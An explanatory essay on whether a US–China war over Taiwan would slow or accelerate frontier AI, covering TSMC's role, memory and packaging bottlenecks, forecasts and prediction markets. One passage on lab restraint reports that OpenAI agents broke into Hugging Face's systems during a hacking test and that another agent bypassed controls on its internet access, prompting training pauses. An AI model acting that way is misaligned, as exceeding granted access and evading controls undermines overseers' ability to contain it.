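# Would a US–China war slow or accelerate frontier AI development?

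## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, called AI labs, do most of that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and others in China. Nearly all the chips on which the American labs train their models come from factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. A war between the two countries would probably start there. It would cut the supply of chips, unsettle the investors who pay for the models, and involve both governments in the industry far more than in peacetime. Some of these effects would slow AI development and others might speed it up, and people who have thought hard about the matter disagree about the net effect. The question is about the effects of a conventional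 war, fought without nuclear weapons, and not about how likely one is.

### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust gradually as they process huge amounts of text, code and practice problems. This takes computing power, or compute. With more compute, a lab can train a bigger model on more material, run more experiments before it settles on a training method, and let the finished model spend longer on each question. The chips that supply compute are scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

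AI companies turn money into better models mostly by spending it on those chips. For the companies whose spending Epoch AI could break down, compute took up between 54% and 62% of the total. The rest goes to salaries, data and ordinary operating costs.

Researchers decide how to use the compute. Most ideas for improving a model fail, and an experienced team uses less compute to find that out. Ideas that work become methods, such as a better way to arrange the calculation or choose the training material. The field calls the gain from such methods algorithmic progress, meaning the same capability for less compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps as much, for that result, as doubling the number of chips, and unlike chips, it doesn't have to be shipped.

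Labs also rely on one another's discoveries. Published papers, models with open weights (which anyone may download and run), engineers who change employers, and even the news that something works all spare a lab the work of finding out for itself.

Much of the argument about war depends on how far one of these inputs can replace another. If better methods can make up for missing chips, a chip shortage hurts less than it first appears. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new methods, so a shortage would slow the search for methods too. AI systems also now do part of the research, so a lab with enough chips can to some extent run its model in place of extra staff.

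### One chip's journey

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run a model. Suppose one comes from Nvidia, the Californian company that had shipped about half of the largest designers' AI chips by late 2025.

Engineers spend a year or longer designing a leading chip, producing computer files that describe its physical layout in detail, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The files go to a fab, or chip factory, in this case one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, meaning that it makes chips to other firms' designs. Google, Amazon and AMD also send it their designs, and no other company could take over that work quickly.

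TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimeters across. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields a batch of processors.

An AI accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make most of the world's supply. They ship it to TSMC in Taiwan, which combines the memory and processor into one unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. In April 2026, American-made chips still had to travel to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end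 the AI investment boom*, a column that first ran in the Financial Times.

After packaging, the accelerator still needs a base layer that carries the connections, a circuit board and final assembly. Epoch AI put the cost of all these components, for the four chip designers it tracks, at roughly $53 billion in 2025. That figure excludes the racks, networking, cooling, power supply and buildings needed to turn accelerators into a working AI system. Taiwanese firms play a large part in that stage too. Sherry Hsiao, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, counted 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan for Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin. The accelerator then goes to an American data center, where it draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven running continuously.

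Output along this chain grows only as fast as its slowest link allows. In late 2025, that link was perhaps memory, according to Epoch AI. The chain therefore had little slack even in peacetime. A war could stop it without damaging a TSMC fab, because closing the sea lanes between South Korea and Taiwan would leave finished processors without memory.

### Why Taiwan, and what kind of war

The dispute over Taiwan dates from the Chinese Civil War, which ended in 1949 with the Communist Party in control of the mainland and the defeated Nationalists on the island. Chinese leaders have vowed since then to take control of Taiwan. The United States does not officially recognize it as an independent state, but gives its government military, diplomatic and economic support. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19,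 2026, President Xi Jinping warned President Trump of "great turbulence" if Washington mishandled the issue. Xi had told Trump in May that the two countries could come into conflict over it. At the time of the summit, a $14 billion package of American missiles, air defenses and anti-drone weapons was still waiting for Trump's approval.

China's disputes with the Philippines over reefs in the South China Sea and with Japan over the Senkaku Islands could also draw in American forces, and a collision or misjudged patrol might start a fight in either place. Taiwan stands apart because of Beijing's political commitment to unification and its military preparations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, notes in its annual threat assessment that China publicly treats unification as a requirement for "national rejuvenation" by 2049 (ODNI,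 2026). It also reports steady but uneven progress on the forces China would use to seize the island and, if necessary, defeat an American intervention.

Chips are probably not China's motive for seeking control of Taiwan. Hsiao argues for the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing's claim to the island long predates the AI boom and would survive without it. Her best evidence is that Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, which would be an odd step for a government that planned to seize those foundries for its own use. Many Taiwanese hope that China will hold back for fear of wrecking an industry it also needs. American export controls weaken that protection, because they have kept the most advanced AI chips out of China since 2022, so China has less to lose if the factories that make them are destroyed.

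Beijing's intentions are harder to establish than its military buildup. In March 2026 ODNI assessed that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It added that Chinese officials see an amphibious landing as extremely difficult, with a high risk of failure. A few months earlier the Pentagon had sounded more alarmed. It believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (Taipei Times, 2026). Both assessments can be true, because an army can be ready for a war that its government has not decided to start. ODNI's judgment about 2027 concerns an invasion, not a blockade, and China appears to practice blockades.

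In early November 2026, Chinese naval and coast guard ships, more than 100 at the peak, held unannounced exercises around Taiwan and across the western Pacific. A senior Taiwanese security official, quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, took the scale as a sign that Beijing was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations. The official is an interested party, and China described the aircraft carrier's part in the drills as routine. On November 28, Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing accuses of seeking independence, doubled the number of top-level local governments it holds from five to ten out of 22. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, a bulletin of the Institute for the Study of War, thinks the result makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national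 elections. ODNI lists Taiwanese politics among the things Beijing will weigh when it considers whether to use force.

A conflict over the island could take several forms, and they would do very different things to AI:

- In a blockade, China cuts sea and air traffic to Taiwan by force or threat and does not invade.
- In a limited war, American and Chinese forces fight for weeks or months and the fighting stays in the region.
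- In a long war, conventional fighting lasts a year or more and draws in both economies.

One kind of conflict can grow into another, and a blockade would disrupt the chip supply even without any shooting between Americans and Chinese. ODNI expects a conflict to disrupt technology supply chains and frighten investors even if the United States stays out, but it uses the phrase "unprecedented economic costs" only for a protracted war with the United States.

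### Slower for whom?

"Would a war slow AI down?" combines three questions. The first is whether the world's best model, whoever builds it, would arrive later than it would have without a war. The second is whether the American or the Chinese frontier would slow, each compared with its own course without a war. The third is whether the leading country would end up further ahead, less far ahead, or behind.

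The answers can point in different directions. Take some fixed level of ability, for instance a model that can do a month of a skilled engineer's work unaided, and suppose that without a war an American lab would reach it in January 2029 and a Chinese lab six months later. With invented dates for three possible wars, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Case | American labs get there | Chinese labs get there | World's best gets there | Gap |
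|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | January 2029 | July 2029 | January 2029 | US ahead by 6 months |
| War hurts American labs more | January 2030 | October 2029 | October 2029 | China ahead by 3 months |
| War hurts Chinese labs more | April 2029 | July 2030 | April 2029 | US ahead by 15 months |
| War spending speeds up American labs | October 2028 | July 2029 | October 2028 | US ahead by 9 months |

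In the third row AI development slows everywhere, but an American general might still count the result as a gain. Someone who mainly worries that dangerous systems will arrive before anyone can control them would look only at the fourth column and prefer the second row, which the general likes least. Disputes about war and AI often go wrong because one side is talking about the gap between the two countries and the other about when dangerous systems will arrive.

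The two countries also start from very different positions. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and production data, puts 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Export controls shut Huawei out of TSMC, so it builds its accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain. Losing Taiwan's fabs would therefore mainly hurt the United States, which also has more chips in reserve.

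Chinese AI progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese labs learn from American models and have been accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American frontier development stalled, Chinese labs would have less to copy. Hsiao reports a general belief that the American lead is months rather than years, though its true size is hard to assess. A strong release from Moonshot in July 2026 made the lead look smaller.

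A model counts as having arrived once it exists, even if the public can't use it. In peacetime, the time between a model's completion and its release is usually short. In a war, a government might keep its best system secret, and outsiders could then mistake the secrecy for a slowdown.

### The path without a war

The question compares AI development during a war with the peacetime path, meaning how AI would have developed without the war. Nobody will observe that path if a war happens. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that continued for three years, the chips sold each quarter would provide sixteen times as much computing power as they do now. If the doubling time stretched to eighteen months, they would provide four times as much. So even without a war, the computing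 power sold each quarter could differ by a factor of four after three years, depending on the doubling time.

There are reasons to doubt the faster projection. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends hold, the leader in June 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and nine gigawatts of electricity. That is roughly thirty times the money and power in little more than five years. Investors might not fund that, or enough power might not be available. Growth has already slowed once, after a surge in 2023.

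Chip counts may also understate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware suits that work better. If AI systems take over much of the research into AI, progress could stop tracking the chip supply altogether. A war that began after that point would interrupt a quite different process of AI development than a war that began next year would.

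The danger of war already affects AI development in peacetime. Washington has tried to reduce its dependence on Taiwan through $52 billion in subsidies authorized in 2022 and later through tariffs. These policies have drawn chip investment to the United States, and some of that capacity would not exist if everyone expected calm in the Taiwan Strait. A forecaster who says a war would set progress back two years is therefore estimating progress both with and without a war, and the peacetime estimate can be as far off as the wartime one.

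## The three main answers and who gives them

Most people who have written about how a war would affect AI expect it to slow progress. A smaller number cite the Manhattan Project and expect a wartime government to speed it up. Others say it depends on the war. The debate is thin, consisting of one essay contest entry, some forum posts, two tiny prediction markets, and several papers on related subjects whose arguments only partly apply.

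### War slows AI

The case has four premises:

1. Frontier AI improves largely because labs keep getting more compute, and more compute means new advanced chips.
2. Nearly all of those chips come from Taiwan, and a war over the island would stop the factories or keep their output from American buyers.
3. Factories elsewhere could not take over for years.
4. Nothing else that a war brings would make up for the missing chips.

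If all four hold, a war delays the next generations of AI, probably by years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, made this case most fully. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drugmaker GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI whose doctoral research was on semiconductor physics. They wrote the paper for a contest on the future of AI, held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work at roughly what a human costs, or less, which they call transformative AGI. They listed ten things that all had to happen, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates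 to get 0.4%. One of the ten was that no war derails the effort, which they gave a probability of 70%.

In a world otherwise on track for transformative AGI, they put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push AGI past 2042 at about 75%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves the 70%. They say they are not experts in war, so they relied on other people's forecasts, and they thought most of the danger came from Taiwan. They then raised their estimate because rivals would have a reason to attack a country close to AGI.

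The 75% is the relevant figure here because it assumes the war happens. It measures only the chance of missing a deadline, so it is a weaker claim than it looks. A three-year interruption would cause a miss if AGI was due in 2041, but not if it was due in 2032. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say only that the delay would last years.

They are most convincing on the second premise, because their argument doesn't need anyone to bomb the factories. Taiwan's government, TSMC's own employees, American forces or Chinese forces might sabotage them. If nobody did, the fabs would still need skilled staff willing to work for an occupier, imported neon gas, parts and support for the machines, and software that foreign suppliers could switch off from abroad. Even if China took the island peacefully and everything kept running, investors might refuse to pay for new fabs there, or Beijing might send the chips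 to Chinese customers. American labs would end up short of chips in each of these cases. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that a conflict would "almost certainly slow down progress in AI". It doubts that China would gain much from capturing the fabs, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers, and China would struggle to win their cooperation after a war.

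How long the shortage would last is much less clear. The same writer cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world chip output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps fifteen years. Part of this ninefold gap probably arises because the estimates cover different things. Matching TSMC's manufacturing process is a far smaller job than rebuilding everything Taiwan contributes, because Samsung and Intel also buy supplies there, and because a finished fab can turn out mostly faulty chips until its staff have learned the process. The fifteen-year figure also describes chips in general, and a government that badly wanted AI accelerators could prioritize them. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI labs would instead have to outbid Apple and other rich customers for whatever capacity survived, though labs can bid far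 more now.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise more than its holders acknowledge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count wars, pandemics, depressions and regulation as events that can derail AI development, but they include no event that could speed it up. They ask whether they have neglected parallel routes to AGI and answer that they haven't, but a wartime crash program would be such a route. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe war, and that one in a hundred such wars produces a program that reaches transformative AGI by 2043 when peacetime development would have missed the date. That adds 0.3 percentage points to their estimate of 0.4%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows whether one in a hundred is too high. Still, because the estimate is so low, even a very small chance of acceleration would change it substantially.

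Two of their ten steps are also hard to reconcile. They think chip production must grow massively before transformative AGI can arrive. An industry that had grown that much would probably have spread to more countries, so losing Taiwan would hurt less than it would today. Their 75% may therefore be too high for a war in the late 2030s. This objection is weak for a war in the next few years, because production is still so concentrated.

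### War speeds AI up

Hardly anyone defends this position whole. One has to assemble it from people who were arguing about something else, and it comes out roughly as follows:

1. Governments at war spend sums that no peacetime legislature would approve.
2. Leaders fighting a war with China would come to see the most capable AI as a weapon that could decide it, and would put some of that money into frontier models.
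3. With money and emergency powers, a government could gather chips, electricity and engineers faster than companies that compete with one another.
4. Combat shows engineers quickly what works, and armies at war adopt new tools without years of procurement.
5. The restraint that labs have begun to show for the sake of safety would end.

A war would then bring more capable AI sooner than peace would.

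Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* gives figures for the first premise. It reports that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and that the Apollo moon program peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. It estimates that three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips for a single hundred-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. That run would use nearly 6,000 times the compute that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would come about two years ahead of schedule.

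Two years is a lot in this field, but Epoch AI's calculation assumes a country that can buy hundreds of billions of dollars of chips at ordinary prices. In a war over Taiwan, most of those chips wouldn't be for sale at any price, so government money would mainly move existing chips from one owner to another. Pooling several companies' chips could support a bigger training run than any one company could manage, but a government can make that gain only once. The third premise, about gathering resources quickly, has the same weakness, because emergency powers can reassign existing resources within the country's reach but can't produce wafers in a fab that has stopped.

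Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known source of the second premise. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would start its own AI project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Neither the prediction nor the recommendation required a war, but the argument from war is that fighting would supply the political will for such a project.

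Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman quote these views to dispute them. If superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else, they argue, a rival who noticed the project would have strong reason to stop it with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers and chip factories. They also doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size. They had in mind a peacetime race that might start a war, but once a war has begun, fear of starting one no longer holds the rival back. The belief that would persuade Congress to fund a giant AI project would also give a rival reason to attack its data centers.

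They also specify how strong the belief has to be. A lead in AI is decisive only if military capability jumps suddenly, because a gradual gain gives rivals time to catch up or interfere, and if the new system can undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. A general who doubts either point would probably rather have drones and missiles this year than a better model in two years. So the second premise depends on what leaders believe about AI when the war begins, and they may not have formed a view. The LessWrong writer thinks there is a decent chance that a war over Taiwan will begin before either government takes AGI seriously.

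The fourth premise has the best evidence, which comes from smaller wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it "close to certain" that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Their main case is Ukraine, where the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Both sides have worked on AI-assisted targeting, partly autonomous drones, and defenses against jamming, in conditions that no test range can reproduce. Russia's Lancet attack drones use small Nvidia computers to recognize targets in the last stage of flight. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now trade battlefield lessons and develop some systems together.

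This is good evidence about weapons but weak evidence about frontier models. Recognizing a vehicle in a video takes only a small model and modest computing power. The war in Ukraine didn't cut California off from its chip supplier, so we can't learn from it what happens when military demand rises and the chip supply collapses in the same month. Kempkey and colleagues deliberately leave out wars between great powers, and they warn that they judge only the direction of an effect, not its size. They also cite the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for the military competition in AI because spending has grown far more slowly than in real arms races. Much of the recent investment in autonomous weapons might have happened without any particular war. An army could get much better at using AI during a war with China even if frontier models stopped improving.

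The fifth premise, about restraint, would have made little sense when Aschenbrenner was writing, because the labs didn't begin to hold themselves back until 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more work after an agent in a training run bypassed controls on its internet access. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry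 coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

International cooperation would be the first thing lost in a war with China, and American labs seem unlikely to agree to slow down during the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues describe a milder form of this pressure to move fast in smaller wars, where commanders short of time and resources may field AI systems that haven't yet been made safe. They call that plausible but highly conditional, partly because armies also want weapons that behave predictably.

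Even so, ending the labs' restraint in a war wouldn't speed up development much if that restraint were still at the level of August 2026, when the pauses lasted weeks. It would matter more if Amodei's proposals had taken hold and labs were deliberately slowing development in peacetime. A government might also impose limits of its own. The labs paused because agents had got out of their control, and an army that depended on those agents would have reasons to worry about losing control too.

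### It depends on the war

People who refuse to pick either side have an argument as well:

1. Chips already in data centers keep working when new ones stop arriving, so a shortage does more damage the longer it lasts.
2. Government programs need time to show results, and a short war may end before they do.
3. If AI systems already do most of the research that improves AI, progress depends less on new chips than it does today.
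4. American and Chinese labs get their chips through different supply chains, so one war can hurt them by different amounts.

It follows that "slower or faster" has no answer until someone says which war, when it comes, and whose AI.

The usual view, given in a comment under the prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, is that the fighting would be too short for military demand to outweigh the disruption to chip supply. That is probably right, but the chip shortage could be longer or shorter than the fighting. A three-week war that wrecks the fabs would cause a shortage lasting years, while a year-long blockade that ends in a settlement could leave the fabs intact and their staff still in Taiwan. The worst case for frontier AI may be a short, very destructive war that cuts off the chip supply and ends before any government has organized a crash program.

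Timing matters at least as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion to delay transformative AGI by years only if it happens before the world has built enough computing hardware. Their 75% estimate allows for wars that stay limited and wars that break out when AGI is nearly finished. Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, considers superintelligence that does what its makers intend. It compares the destruction of Taiwan's industry in March 2026 with its destruction in November 2026, assuming that the world's output of compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the share that goes to AI grows 1.5-fold. AI compute output would then grow about 3.4-fold a year, so AI chips would be arriving more than twice as fast just before a November cutoff as before a March one. At any similar growth rate, each year without a war leaves the labs with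 a much larger stock of chips to use if supply stops.

Automated research could change the answer in either direction. A lab whose AI systems run their own experiments and improve their own training methods can keep making progress on a fixed number of chips for a while, though nobody knows how long. But the same development would draw both governments' attention to AI. The LessWrong writer expects that if leaders recognized the importance of AGI in the middle of a war, they would start secret Manhattan Projects and attack each other's fabs and data centers, leaving little room for safety research. The writer adds that severe enough sabotage by both countries might delay AGI significantly. So automation would make AI progress less vulnerable to a war that only disrupts the chip supply, but more vulnerable to a war fought over AI.

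The answer depends on the country, because losing Taiwan would hurt both. The LessWrong writer is unsure who would gain. The United States relies heavily on Taiwan, but China also gets much of its compute from there, and Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would keep TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum post, describes a worse outcome for the United States as one of several possible futures. In it, China wins control of Taiwan, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and Chinese AI becomes the best in the world by 2030 or earlier. One reader objected that a halt in trade between the two countries, the destruction of their power grids with electromagnetic weapons, or large-scale cyberattacks would set both back. Another worried that if China drew level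 simply by cutting the United States off from Taiwan, neither country would have a lead that gave it time to work on safety.

China could also speed up without much fighting. The LessWrong writer points out that undamaged Taiwanese factories are something to bargain with. If China blockaded Taiwan or seized a few small outlying islands, the United States might agree in a settlement to loosen its export controls, or even to give China access to TSMC or ASML technology. A president who doubted that AGI mattered much might see this as a new market for American companies. Chinese labs would then have more compute than they would have had in peacetime.

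### Forecasts that assume a war

Very few people have addressed the question directly by forecasting AI progress in the event of a war. The LessWrong writer complains that AI forecasters mostly ignore the possibility of war, or assume that any war with China would be about AI. The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most widely read AI forecasts, doesn't mention a conflict in its overall estimates. The writer says it is reasonable to leave out wars as long as forecasters say so and give a rough idea of how likely a war is. The writer found two earlier discussions of AI timelines during a war, both more than two years old, and asks people with more knowledge to build a proper model.

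Two prediction markets fill part of the gap. On Manifold, the market on whether a China–Taiwan war would shorten AI timelines stood at 18% in December 2025. Its creator wanted to know whether the disruption of the chip industry would outweigh the boost from massive military research, which is very close to the question here. The traders clearly expected the disruption to be larger, but there seem to have been only about fifteen of them, and they were betting play money.

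The terms are a bigger problem than the small number. The creator planned to settle the market using a question about when AGI will arrive on Metaculus, another forecasting site, or some other measure if the war came after that question had closed. The creator was also open to changing the rules. If there is no war, the market is void. If a war does break out and the Metaculus date moves back three years, that shift will reflect what forecasters think in the first weeks of the war, when the news is frightening and nobody knows which factories are still running. If they had seen the war coming, the earlier forecast may already have included part of its effect. The 82% on the other side isn't all a bet on delay, because it includes the chance of no clear change.

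Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030* is narrower and easier to settle. Traders bet on how much computing power a dollar will buy in a top AI chip ten years after an invasion, compared with just before it. They put a 19% chance on chips being the same value or worse, and 29% on more than an eightfold gain. The median is a little under fourfold, whereas doubling every two and a half years would give a sixteenfold gain over the decade. These odds imply that chips would keep improving, but slowly. With only about five traders, though, they mostly reflect a few interested people's guesses. The market also doesn't measure supply, and a chip can be excellent value on paper while no factory can make enough of them.

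The 75% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and the 18% from Manifold both imply that a war would slow AI development, but neither shows how long the delay would be. None of these forecasts has separate estimates for a blockade and a long war, or for American and Chinese labs.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to facts, and people can investigate many of them without waiting for a war:

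- How soon could other factories replace Taiwan's AI chips? If it takes 20 months, the case for a slowdown is a case for a bad interruption. If it takes a decade, almost nothing on the other side could outweigh it.
- Would South Korean memory and Japanese chip materials still reach whichever factories were working? A fab in Arizona is no help without them.
- How far could labs get on the chips they already have, by improving their methods and letting AI systems do more of the research?
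- Would private investors keep paying for frontier models through sanctions and a market crash?
- Would defense budgets add more money than private investors withdrew? Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo impress people partly because they leave out how much companies now spend in peacetime.
- Would the armed forces put compute and engineers into frontier models, or take them away for weapons that they could use within months? The Second World War offers examples of both.
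- Would American labs lose their Chinese-born researchers, through suspicion, new rules or the researchers' own decision to leave?
- How much would secrecy cost? A government that classified frontier research would hide each lab's discoveries from the other American labs as well as from the enemy.
- Could Chinese labs keep improving under blockade, with chips made at home and fewer American models to learn from?
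- Would the leading labs survive as working organizations, with their data centers, power supplies and staff intact?

The answer to nearly all of these depends on the type of war. A blockade with no shooting might do most of the damage to the chip supply that a shooting war would, while the armed forces drew away almost no engineers. A war of several years could give other countries time to build fabs that would not be finished in a short war.

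## Taiwan's AI chips and how fast they could be replaced

How quickly Taiwan's AI chips could be replaced depends on which part of its work others would have to take over. Taiwan supplies the AI industry with processors, advanced packaging and finished servers. Other countries already assemble some of the servers, but almost nobody else does the packaging.

### What Taiwan supplies

TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), also using TrendForce data, gives TSMC's 2024 share as 64.4%. The world has become more dependent on TSMC while Washington has been spending money to reduce that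 dependence.

Those figures include the cheap chips in cars and washing machines, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI finds that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers, and essentially all the CoWoS packaging. (The nanometer figures are now names for generations of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer one.) A lab that designs its own chip still depends on TSMC. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that TSMC also makes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño.

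Servers would be easier to replace than chips. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most of the world's AI servers, and Foxconn alone has about 40% of the market (Castro Bugarín, *El "epicentro" de la IA*, 2026). But Foxconn also has factories abroad, and its American hub can make 2,000 AI server racks a week (Focus Taiwan, *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace*, 2026). If they were all Nvidia racks with 72 accelerators each, that would be enough for about 7.5 million accelerators a year. The hub would still need cables, cooling parts and circuit boards, many of them from Taiwan, but finding other suppliers for those is much easier than finding another TSMC.

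No part of this industry has much spare capacity. A Taiwanese analyst quoted in 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) expected TSMC's capacity use to rise from 96% to 100% by the end of 2026. An emergency order at a TSMC plant in Arizona would therefore displace another customer's order.

### How supply could stop with every fab intact

If China closed the sea and air around Taiwan without attacking anything on the island, finished accelerators would stop leaving on the first day. South Korean memory would also stop arriving, so the packaging lines would run only until they used up their stock.

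Taiwan's fabs also need electricity day and night, and even a brief dip in power can ruin the wafers being processed. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Gas-fired power stations generate close to half of its electricity, the gas comes by tanker, and the island's storage tanks hold only days of supply. The government could keep the fabs going for a while by burning more coal and cutting off other users, but it is unclear how long voters would accept blackouts at home so that TSMC could make chips it couldn't ship.

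The fabs also need a constant flow of supplies and engineers from abroad. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces lithography machines to the Netherlands and Japan, specialty chemicals to Japan, and design software to the United States, South Korea and Europe. Some of the chemicals spoil within months, so a fab can't stockpile years' worth. Engineers from ASML and other toolmakers work at TSMC's fabs, and their employers would probably bring them home at the first sign of war. Without them, machines would drift out of adjustment and worn parts would not be replaced.

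Pham and Scholten think this dependence helps deter a war, because China couldn't run the fabs it captured. If deterrence fails, though, the same dependence would let China shut down the fabs with a blockade, without attacking them. China could also restrict rare-earth exports, which could slow work in Arizona as well. TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses fewer rare-earth components in case this happens, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

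Fabs would take time to restart even after a settlement. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps over around three months, so a fab that stops abruptly loses much of its unfinished wafers. Staff then have to clean the rooms, recalibrate each machine and run test wafers until the results are stable. After a short blockade, fabs might lose a few months of output on top of what they lost during it.

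Bomb damage is far worse, because only ASML can replace an extreme ultraviolet machine. An occupied fab might not restart at all without the willing staff and foreign support that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe.

### What is left outside Taiwan

TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest insurance against losing Taiwan's chip production. President Trump attended the groundbreaking for its fifth phase on December 4, 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) describes the $265 billion investment that includes this phase. Only the first fab is producing. At the ceremony, Apple's Tim Cook said he expected over 100 million Arizona-made chips for Apple products in 2026, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of server processors from there. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*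 (2026) warns that the fab's wafer output can't be worked out from these numbers, because chips vary so much in size.

The dates for the next plants come mostly from TSMC's October earnings call and an interview with TSMC executive Kevin Zhang. *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (NOWnews, 2026) and *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) report the call, and *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축* (정) covers the interview. Elon Musk gave the dates for Terafab, a chip complex he plans to build in Texas.

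| Plant | What it would make | When |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm processors | In production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm processors | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm processors and newer | 2028 at the earliest; official target, end of the decade |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3 nm processors | 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |
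| TSMC Arizona, packaging plant | CoWoS packaging | Before 2029 |
| Terafab | Processors | Second half of 2028; Musk admits the date is very uncertain |

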